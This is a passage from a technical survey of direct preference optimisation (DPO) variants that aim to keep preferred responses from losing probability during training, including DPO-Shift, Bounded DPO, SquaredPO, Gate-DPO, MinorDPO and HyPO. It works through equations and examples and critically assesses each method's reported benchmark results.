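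Choosing $\alpha$ is hard. For a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, *Rethinking DPO* found that the loss behaved much like DPO's when $\alpha$ was 0.01 or 0.1, and favoured policies far from the reference when $\alpha$ was 10. A value of 1 worked well in that example.

The same paper then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, an extreme setting meant to show the end result of training with each loss. With the supervised term, the probability of the preferred responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached 0%, but the policy still moved far from its reference, with a KL divergence of 347 compared with 372 under DPO. When asked to solve $x^2 + 3 = 12$, it produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The term did better in the refusal experiment, where training was more ordinary and the term prevented the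 collapse.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, supports the preferred response only when its probability is below the reference model's:

$$u = \beta\big[\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big].$$

When the preferred response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, this loss is the same as ordinary DPO. When it is less likely, the weight on the preferred response is $1 + \lambda$ times the weight on the rejected one, or six times with the original setting of $\lambda = 5$. In the worked example from the first section, where the log-ratios are −1 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one, the penalty cancels the whole margin of 5, so the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693.

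The penalty stops the preferred response's probability from falling much below its starting value, but does nothing to raise it above that value. The loss can still approach zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever nonzero probability the preferred response has. In a toy task with four possible responses per prompt, *Rethinking DPO* found that DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses from losing probability. For one prompt, however, the preferred response's probability hardly changed, and responses absent from the data gained probability instead.

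### Weaker pressure on the rejected response

Other repairs reduce the downward push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = \beta\,(\rho_w - f\rho_l).$$

The ratio of the weights is then $1/f$, which is 1.05 when $f = 0.95$ and 2 when $f = 0.5$.

Yang and colleagues compared the effect of one training step under DPO-Shift with one under DPO. To a first approximation, the difference in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to

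$$(1 - f)\,\langle g_w, g_l \rangle,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the two responses' gradients. The difference in a smoothed measure of preference accuracy is proportional to

$$(1 - f)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big).$$

For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of test pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. Reducing $f$ therefore usually helps the preferred response but shrinks the margin. When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, the model soon produced unreadable text.

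With $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean that the model assigns the text a higher probability. This comparison measures displacement but not the quality of the model's own answers.

The evidence on quality is weaker. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10, the Llama model scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. With a 7B Qwen model, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO, although a schedule that raised $f$ from 0.95 to 1 scored 7.04 against DPO's 6.88. Of the 16 settings Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, which could easily be chance. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge was given the dataset's reference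 answer and told to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

DPO-Shift leaves the benefit of lowering the rejected response unlimited. Bounded DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, caps it. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$u = \beta\Big[\rho_w - \log\big(\lambda e^{\rho_l} + 1 - \lambda\big)\Big], \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

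Even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero, the logarithm cannot go below $\log(1 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, eliminating the rejected response therefore adds at most 0.69 to the bracket. After that, the loss can improve only if the preferred response becomes more likely. The weight on the rejected response also shrinks:

$$\frac{d_l}{d_w} = \frac{\lambda e^{\rho_l}}{\lambda e^{\rho_l} + 1 - \lambda}.$$

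For $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0025 when the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −6. It is a soft gate computed from the policy's own probability.

The bound also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If every training step lowers the loss, that probability cannot drop below $(1 - \lambda)$ times its reference value, which is half when $\lambda = 0.5$. In the worked example, it had fallen below this limit, to 37% of its reference value, and the Bounded DPO loss is 0.709, higher than at the start. The proof covers only one pair, and with a whole dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. Bounded DPO also has no finite target. With one pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 1, so a long enough run can still move far from the reference.

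*Rethinking DPO* compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are percentages.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

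Bounded DPO scored highest each time, but the differences are small and each score comes from a single training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. In the 100-epoch test, Bounded DPO also stayed closest to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 177 compared with 240 for DPO-Positive.

### Separate targets for the two responses

IPO sets a finite target for the margin, but still allows both responses to fall together. Cal-DPO, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets a target for each response instead. It adds two squared terms to a DPO-style loss:

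$$\Big(\rho_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\rho_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are 5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. In the worked example, the preferred response's log-ratio of −1 is far below its target, so the first term pushes it up strongly. The rejected response's log-ratio of −6 is past its target, so the second term pushes it back up slightly. Scaling both probabilities by the same factor changes this loss but not the DPO or IPO loss.

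The weakness is that every pair has the same targets, whether the preferred response is much better or only slightly better. Some targets are also impossible to reach. With $\beta = 0.01$, the preferred response's target is 50, but a response with a reference log-probability of −40 can't have a log-ratio above 40.

Other losses separate the two responses without fixed targets. One variant of direct imitation learning (DIL), a method that derives its losses from imitation learning, uses

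$$\log(1 + e^{-\rho_w}) + \log(1 + e^{\rho_l}).$$

Its weights are $\sigma(-\rho_w)$ and $\sigma(\rho_l)$, so the push on each response depends only on that response. In the worked example they are 0.73 and 0.0025, so the loss still pushes the preferred response up strongly but has almost stopped pushing the rejected one down. In runs that Chen and colleagues tracked, this loss stayed well inside the disentanglement band.

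### Replacing the KL divergence

DPO's logarithms come from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, so a different penalty gives a different loss. Let $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a response's probability ratio, the exponential of its log-ratio. An f-divergence measures the distance between the policy and its reference as

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

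The KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. Repeating the derivation of DPO with another suitable $f$ gives

$$u = \beta\,\big[f'(t_w) - f'(t_l)\big],$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues designed chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) to prevent over-optimisation. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL one:

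$$f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2 + t \log t, \qquad f'(t) = t + \log t.$$

The extra $t$ makes it much harder for the policy to concentrate on a few responses. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the optimal policy makes one response 148 times as likely as the reference model does, while leaving the probability of a second response unchanged. The first response's reward must then exceed the second's by 0.5 under the KL penalty, but by 15.2 under χPO. A modest error in the learned preferences therefore has less effect on the policy.

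In the gradient, χPO multiplies DPO's weight on each response by $1 + t$, which favours the preferred response whenever its probability ratio is higher. In the worked example, the factors are 1.37 and 1.00. But if both responses have become very unlikely, both factors are close to 1 and the weights are almost equal again, so the rebalancing is weakest when the preferred response has already lost most of its probability.

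#### Two conditions on the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, worked out which functions $f$ are suitable. Their first condition determines whether the derivation works at all. For a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, it is

$$f'(t) \to -\infty \quad \text{as} \quad t \to 0.$$

This guarantees that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability, which the derivation needs to express rewards through probability ratios. The chi-squared penalty alone fails the condition because its slope at zero is −1, so Huang and colleagues had to add the KL term. Pipano and colleagues proved that $f$ does not also need to be convex, as earlier work had required.

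The second condition, which concerns displacement, is that $f$ must reach its lowest value at $t \ge 1$. It comes from C2-DPO's narrower objective, which penalises only the responses in the dataset yet leads to the same DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues proved that this equivalence holds for every $f$ that meets the first condition.

Under the narrower objective, a response in the dataset adds $\pi_{\text{ref}} f(t)$ to the penalty, while responses outside it add nothing. Suppose $f$ is lowest at some $c \le 1$, and some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside. If a response in the dataset has more than $c$ times its reference probability, moving the excess to the outside response lowers the penalty without lowering the reward. The optimal policy therefore gives every response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability, including the preferred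 one. The assumption about rewards is mild, since nearly all possible responses are outside the dataset.

For the KL divergence, $t \log t$ is lowest at $1/e$, about 0.37. Ordinary DPO therefore fails the condition, and the narrower objective reduces the preferred response's probability to at most 37% of its reference value. The limit for χPO is 57%, which suggests less displacement but does not rule it out.

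Meeting the condition does not guarantee protection. If $c = 1$, the result implies only that the optimal probability is no higher than the reference value, so it can still be much lower. Pipano and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but not proved sufficient. The condition also concerns optimal policies, not how the policy changes during training.

#### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues chose a nonconvex function that meets both conditions:

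$$f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2, \qquad f'(t) = \frac{\log t}{t}.$$

Its lowest point is at $t = 1$. The resulting method, SquaredPO, resembles DPO with a separate, self-adjusting $\beta$ for each response:

$$u = \frac{\beta}{t_w}\,\rho_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\,\rho_l.$$

If the probability of a preferred response falls to half its reference value, the effective $\beta$ for that response doubles. Pipano and colleagues argue that this strengthens the regularisation and helps the probability recover. The method adds no new setting to tune, although their code caps the multiplier to avoid numerical overflow.

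One experiment compared DPO with SquaredPO by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Both shares were lower for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, at 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost some probability with SquaredPO, but the largest falls disappeared.

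GPT-4 then compared summaries from the trained Llama models with those of the model before preference training. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's steep decline, but its summaries were never more than about one percentage point better than the starting model's. After one epoch, the three methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The experiment shows that SquaredPO remains stable during long training, but it doesn't show that the model learns more with SquaredPO than with the other methods.

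The choice of $\beta$ may explain much of this. Pipano and colleagues used 0.01 for every method without tuning it for SquaredPO. At that value, DPO needs a margin of 500 for $u$ to reach 5, where the gradient has almost vanished. SquaredPO reaches that point when the rejected response's log-probability falls by only 4.7, if the preferred response stays at its reference value. The same $\beta$ therefore stops SquaredPO much closer to the reference than DPO. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ might also have avoided some of the decline.

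The earlier three-response example also suggests that the self-adjusting $\beta$ is not the whole explanation. Policies A and B have the same margin, but policy B gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of only 6% and 2%. The table lists each policy's loss with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Method | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| DPO with supervised loss, α = 1 | 1.151 | 3.453 |
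| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.640 | 1.198 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.654 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| χPO | 0.594 | 0.635 |
| SquaredPO | 0.614 | 0.009 |

Five of the repairs have a higher loss for policy B, though only slightly higher for DPO-Shift. SquaredPO has a far lower loss for policy B because its self-adjustment applies to both responses. The effective $\beta$ has grown about 7-fold for the preferred response but 20-fold for the rejected one. SquaredPO's loss therefore does not rule out a fall in the probability of both responses. In the experiments, it probably protected the preferred response largely because the gradient faded early.

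SquaredPO also limits how much the probability of a preferred response can rise. The function $\log t / t$ peaks when the response is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and beyond that point the gradient lowers its probability.

### Rescaling the two gradients

Reward calibration, the remedy that Chen and colleagues derived from the disentanglement band, works with many existing losses. Despite its name, it uses no reward model or other external score. It rescales only the two gradients and leaves the value of the loss unchanged.

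The middle of the band, on a logarithmic scale, is the ratio of the gradient lengths:

$$r^* = \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert}.$$

If the loss has a weight ratio $r = d_w/d_l$, the method multiplies the preferred response's gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the rejected response's by the same factor, which makes the new ratio $r^*$. In DPO, where $r = 1$, this gives more weight to the response with the smaller gradient norm.

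The effect is clear in the two pairs from the earlier table where DPO moved both responses in the same direction. The gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

| Lengths of $g_w$ and $g_l$ | Method | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | DPO | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 1 and 2 | Calibrated DPO | +0.57 | −1.13 |
| 2 and 1 | DPO | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 and 1 | Calibrated DPO | +1.13 | −0.57 |

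Calibration gives both responses the right direction in each case, but the margin grows more slowly.

Measuring the full gradients would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate their lengths from the model's output layer, or from the last trainable layers when training only small added modules. They also smooth the ratios over recent steps because single pairs are noisy. The correction therefore follows the average pair and can be wrong for an unusual one. With this method, training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

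That Mistral model averaged 24.26 on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics after ordinary DPO and 36.44 after calibrated DPO. This brought DPO level with five other losses, which already scored between 35.9 and 36.4 without calibration. Adding calibration to those losses changed their averages by between −0.05 and +0.39.

The uncalibrated DPO score is suspicious. Another uncalibrated method, direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), had exactly the same scores as DPO on three of the six benchmarks: 11.66, 29.12 and 22.70. The first and last are close to chance on those multiple-choice tests. Yet the DPO model scored 37.60 on GSM8K, as well as the models without such low scores elsewhere. Ordinary instability is unlikely to produce identical scores under two different losses, so a failed run or an evaluation error may account for much of the 12-point gain.

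The gains were smaller elsewhere. Calibration raised DPO's average from 44.80 to 45.28 with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average rose from 26.91 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the amount of smoothing. An AI judge also preferred the calibrated Pythia model's answers to open-ended questions over the uncalibrated model's in 70.6% of comparisons, which gives the Pythia result some support. Together, these results suggest that calibration can rescue a DPO run with unbalanced gradients but does little for one that is already working well.

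### Keeping preference training within a supervised region

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, return to supervised training but use it as a constraint. They divide the model's parameters into the main network $\phi$ and small adapter modules $\theta$, and minimise the DPO loss subject to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \phi) \;\le\; \min_{\phi'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \phi').$$

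The left side is the supervised loss on good answers, and the right side is the lowest value of that loss that the main network could reach with the current adapters. Preference training can therefore choose only among models that remain optimal for the supervised task. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation contains another.

Solving the constrained problem exactly would take too much computation. At each step, the algorithm instead copies the model and briefly trains the copy on the supervised data to estimate the right side of the constraint. It then updates the original model with the DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the remaining gap. In practice, the constraint is a soft penalty, and training can violate it if the DPO loss improves enough.

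For the main network, the penalty's gradient equals that of an added supervised loss. For the adapters, it is the difference between the supervised gradient computed with the main network and the one computed with the copy. This difference disappears once the main network reaches its supervised optimum, so the adapters can then learn preferences without the penalty affecting them.

The loss has one more term, which penalises pairs whose rejected response has the longer gradient. This term protects the preferred response, because Jian and colleagues' bounds guarantee that its probability does not fall when its gradient is the longer one. They present the term as a safeguard against raising the rejected response's probability, but their bounds allow that probability to rise even when the preferred response has the longer gradient.

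Jian and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with two small models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the bilevel method | 49.3% | 54.4% |

For the Qwen model, DPO erased all the gains from supervised fine-tuning, while the bilevel method added another five percentage points. This supports continued supervision when the task has few correct answers. But only the bilevel models kept learning from correct solutions, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the constraint from that of extra supervised training.

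## Gates computed from the model's own probabilities

DPO-Shift applies the same factor to every rejected response at a given training step, regardless of how unlikely each has become. A gate computed from the model's probabilities can vary from pair to pair.

### How Gate-DPO works

Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO pushes down rejected responses less when they are already very unlikely, because suppressing such responses causes the most squeezing.

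The method first measures how unlikely the rejected response is. Let $p_t$ be the policy's probability for the response's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sequence-level version takes the geometric mean over all $T$ tokens:

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right).$$

It then passes this number through a sigmoid with threshold $\tau$ and sharpness $\alpha$, and multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the result:

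$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho_w - g\rho_l]\big).$$

The code detaches $g$, which means that it treats the gate as a constant when it computes the gradient. The weights on the two responses are therefore

$$d_w = \beta\sigma\big(-\beta[\rho_w - g\rho_l]\big), \qquad d_l = g\,d_w.$$

The ratio $d_w/d_l$ is $1/g$, as in DPO-Shift, but here it depends on the pair and on the current policy.

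A second version of the gate is designed to detect a few very unlikely tokens that an average can hide. It replaces the geometric mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.005. Both versions use a sharpness of 50 and produce one gate value per response.

| Measured probability $s$ | Sequence-level gate | Token-level gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
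| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.44 |

Suppose a rejected response has 20 tokens, 17 with probability 0.5 and three with probability 0.001. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.20, so the sequence-level gate is 0.99 and has almost no effect. Their 10th percentile is 0.001, so the token-level gate is 0.45.

Since $s$ can't be negative, each gate has a minimum value of $\sigma(-\alpha\tau)$, shown in the last row of the table. The token-level gate therefore removes at most 56% of the rejected response's share of the push, however improbable the response becomes, while the sequence-level gate can remove more than 99%.

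Both gates depend on a response's current probability, not on how far that probability has fallen. A rejected response that was improbable under the reference model therefore gets a weak downward push from the first step.

### Why gating delays saturation

DPO scales the updates for both responses by the same weight, which shrinks as the rejected response's probability falls. If that probability collapses, the update that raises the preferred response's probability vanishes too. Gate-DPO counts only part of the fall, which keeps the shared weight higher for longer.

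In the worked example from the first section, the log-ratios were −1 and −6, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the rejected response has 20 tokens, its log-probability of −48 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.091 and a sequence-level gate of 0.39. DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.038. With the gate, the weight on the preferred response rises to 0.047 and the weight on the rejected response falls to 0.018.

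The gated losses still saturate eventually, but at lower log-ratios than DPO. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, DPO's weight falls to about 5% of $\beta$ when the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −30. The same point comes at about −69 with the token-level gate at its floor, and at about −4,500 with the sequence-level gate at its floor, which most responses cannot reach.

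Mouiche and Bahi tracked the average weight on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data, it fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with either gate. Gating slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the weight fell by only 5% under DPO.

### What the Gate-DPO experiments measured

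Mouiche and Bahi trained four models with between 410 million and seven billion parameters, each on about 5,000 pairs for five or six epochs. For Pythia-410M on the dialogue data, the table shows how log-probabilities changed from those of the fine-tuned starting model. "Unrelated" covers answers to other questions, scrambled sentences and similar text.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
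|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reduced the margin by about 40%, but the preferred responses gained probability instead of losing it. The rejected responses fell by about 7.5 instead of 26. Fine-tuning on both responses before DPO had helped in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, but it did not help here, and the preferred responses still lost 12.2.

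Cal-DPO, which gives each response a finite target, achieved almost the same result without a gate. Adding a gate raised its gain on preferred responses from 1.03 to about 1.5. The case for gating is therefore much stronger for plain DPO than for a loss that already limits the two log-ratios.

Displacement varied widely under DPO. On the dialogue data, the preferred responses lost 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. Under Gate-DPO, the preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback with Pythia-410M, where a loss of 7.33 under DPO became a gain of 11.82. A gain that large suggests that training had come to resemble supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, because an almost closed gate leaves little of the gradient except the part that raises their probability.

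A strong gate can also let the rejected response's probability rise. With LLaMA-7B and the token-level gate, rejected responses ended slightly above their starting point (+0.08), and further above it when the model had the extra fine-tuning first (+2.17). Mouiche and Bahi attribute this to overlap between the two gradients. $1/g$ had probably passed the upper limit of the disentanglement band.

#### How much depends on the settings

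In a separate sweep on Pythia-410M, sharpness made little difference, as the change in the preferred responses varied by less than 0.6 for sharpness values between 10 and 90. The sequence-level threshold mattered more. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the preferred responses' gain from 3.50 to 5.79, with no sign of a peak, so this measure alone can't identify the best setting.

The DPO baseline in the sweep lost 4.84 on the preferred responses, compared with 11.90 in the main experiment, although the paper gives the same model and training budget for both. The gating effect has the same sign in both experiments, but its size is uncertain.

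The experiments do not show whether the gate needs to be selective. Lowering the sharpness to 10 raised the sequence-level gate's floor from 0.007 to 0.27 but hardly changed the results. The token-level gate works about as well with a floor of 0.44. Both gates averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training, so multiplying every rejected log-ratio by a constant of about 0.65 might have had much the same effect. DPO-Shift is the closest comparison, but its factor follows a schedule and was not matched to the gates' average.

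#### The evidence on answer quality

Mouiche and Bahi compared responses to 30 UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to judge which of two responses was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Across 32 comparisons between a gated method and its ungated version, the gated version's win rate ranged from 52.0% to 68.7%.

With 30 prompts, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The comparisons also share the same prompts, so 32 wins out of 32 is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages are puzzling because the paper describes two runs of 30 decisions with no ties allowed, which can produce only multiples of one sixtieth, and neither 52.0% nor 68.7% is a multiple of one sixtieth.

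The judges' criterion was also a poor test of fluency. In one case, GPT-5.4 preferred a DPO answer that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, because the gated model's answer was off topic. Repetition loops were frequent with and without gating, and Mouiche and Bahi attribute them to the small training budget. They leave human ratings, standard benchmarks and the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

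### Does a detached gate minimise a fixed loss?

Because the code detaches the gate, Gate-DPO does not follow the gradient of the loss it records. For the sequence-level gate, a short calculation shows that it does not, in general, minimise any other fixed loss either.

Let $u = \rho_w - g\rho_l$ and $c(u) = \beta\sigma(-\beta u)$. Training pushes the preferred response's log-probability with strength $c$ and the rejected one's with strength $-gc$. If both pushes came from one fixed loss, the effect of $\rho_l$ on the first push would equal the effect of $\rho_w$ on the second, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The two effects are

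$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial \rho_l} = -c'(u)\,(g + g'\rho_l), \qquad \frac{\partial(-gc)}{\partial \rho_w} = -c'(u)\,g,$$

where $g'$ is the rate at which the gate changes with $\rho_l$. They are equal only if the gate is not changing or the rejected response is exactly at its reference probability. Elsewhere, no function of the two log-ratios has these pushes as its gradient. DPO and a constant DPO-Shift factor pass the test because their $g'$ is zero.

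Training on a single pair is still orderly. The ratio of the pushes depends only on $\rho_l$, so every small enough step increases the fixed quantity

$$\Phi = \rho_w - \int_0^{\rho_l} g(r)\,dr.$$

The rest of the formula affects only the size of the step, so training on one pair can't cycle. This guarantee doesn't extend to a dataset, because the pairs share parameters. A step that raises $\Phi$ for one pair can lower it for another, and the weights $c$ that balance the pairs keep changing. With a fixed loss, a small enough step on the whole dataset always lowers the average loss, but Gate-DPO has no equivalent guarantee.

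The recorded loss can also rise while each training step does what the method intends, which would make training appear to a developer to be getting worse. In the earlier example, the 20-token rejected response has a reference log-probability of −42. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability and the rejected response's log-ratio falls from −7 to −20, the recorded loss rises from 0.583 to 0.635 because the gate closes faster than the log-ratio grows in magnitude.

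Differentiating through the gate would restore a fixed loss but create an unintended target. In this example, the gradient would raise the rejected response's probability once its log-ratio fell below about −7. A better option is to put $\Phi$ inside the DPO loss, as $-\log\sigma(\beta\Phi)$, which keeps the same ratio between the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses and gives training a fixed objective. Bounded DPO already has this form, but its gate depends on the log-ratio instead of on token probabilities.

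Adding a detached gate to another loss can change what that loss guarantees. IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ stops at a target margin of 5. With a gate of 0.02 on the rejected log-ratio, a pair whose preferred response has not moved would reach that target only when the rejected log-ratio fell to −250. The target therefore no longer limits the actual margin, although the push towards −250 is weak and the measured margins under gated IPO were slightly smaller than under IPO.

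### MinorDPO's one-sided penalty

MinorDPO, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, introduced two years earlier, uses a hard gate and needs no threshold to tune:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho_w - \max(0, \rho_l)]\big).$$

The loss pushes the rejected response's probability down only while that response is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model. Once it is less likely, the loss only pushes the preferred response's probability up. In the worked example, the rejected response's log-ratio of −6 counts as zero, so its weight is zero and the preferred response's weight is 0.052. This is an ordinary fixed loss because the gate is part of the function that training differentiates.

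The probability of the rejected response starts at its reference value. It usually rises above that value only because training on the preferred response raises it too, and MinorDPO then pushes it back down. Most of the margin therefore has to come from the preferred response.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on mathematics pairs whose two responses were very similar, where shared words cause the most trouble. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model for one epoch of more than 3,000 steps and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. DPO scored worst at every setting. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta$ of 0.02 or 0.04, its outputs degenerated into repeated tokens, and the researchers could not score them. MinorDPO scored best at both learning rates they tried, ahead of DPO-Positive, and it raised the probability of the preferred responses.

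The MinorDPO paper acknowledges that weaker pressure on rejected responses may leave the model undertrained on some data, and suggests a higher learning rate to compensate. In safety training, for example, if the reference model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, MinorDPO applies no direct pressure to bring that below 40%. The harmful answer becomes rarer only if the preferred response gains probability at its expense.

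### HyPO and premature satisfaction

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) addresses a problem that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call premature satisfaction. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so its gradient can fade while the policy still ranks a preference pair wrongly.

Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The margin in the DPO loss is $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. A pair is pessimistic if $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, meaning that the reference model finds the rejected response more likely. HyPO replaces the margin with

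$$\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO ignores the reference model on pessimistic pairs and matches DPO on all others. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The policy still favours the rejected response, but DPO's margin is 2, which reduces the gradient weight to 0.12. HyPO's margin is −1, which gives a weight of 0.73. With the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the differences would have to be −30 and −10 for the same relative effect. At −3 and −1, the weights would be almost the same, at 0.045 for DPO and 0.052 for HyPO.

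HyPO's gate depends only on the frozen reference model. It never changes during training, and the method minimises a fixed loss.

#### How much of the gain comes from the gate

Yuan and colleagues first compared the two losses on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with identical settings. The policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 55.9% of test pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO also won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

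The main results combine the gate with a better reference model, trained with SimPO (a preference loss that uses no reference model), and a constant of 10 that every pair's margin has to overcome. With these additions, the Llama base model's length-controlled win rate was 34.7%, compared with 24.3% for DPO, 30.7% for SimPO and 31.8% for TR-DPO. Averaged over four AlpacaEval scores for the base and chat versions of Llama 3, HyPO with both additions led DPO by 8.9 percentage points. With the gate alone, the lead was 4.7 points, so the gate accounts for about half of it.

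HyPO does not prevent displacement of the preferred response, because both halves of the gradient still share one weight, which HyPO makes larger on pessimistic pairs. It also lets the policy move further from its reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -30$, the margin must grow by 30 more than under DPO before the gradient fades to the same level.

Pessimistic pairs are common, making up about 45% of UltraFeedback even with the reference model trained by SimPO. Many may be pessimistic only because the preferred response is longer, since longer texts have lower total log-probabilities and HyPO does not correct for length. Consistent with this, HyPO with the Mistral chat model raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-controlled rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%.

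#### A gated penalty on a third response

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* uses a similar test on the current policy. When the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, an extra penalty lowers the probability of a third response, which the reference model generates by always picking the most probable token. The method improved length-controlled win rates over the baselines by about 5% (relative) with a Llama model and 4% with a Gemma model.

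This gate is unusual because it is designed to control where probability goes, while most gates don't act on responses outside the pair. Its target is also already very likely, so harmful squeezing is less of a concern. But the reference model's own answer may be good, and the gate cannot detect that.

### CompassDPO and suspect labels

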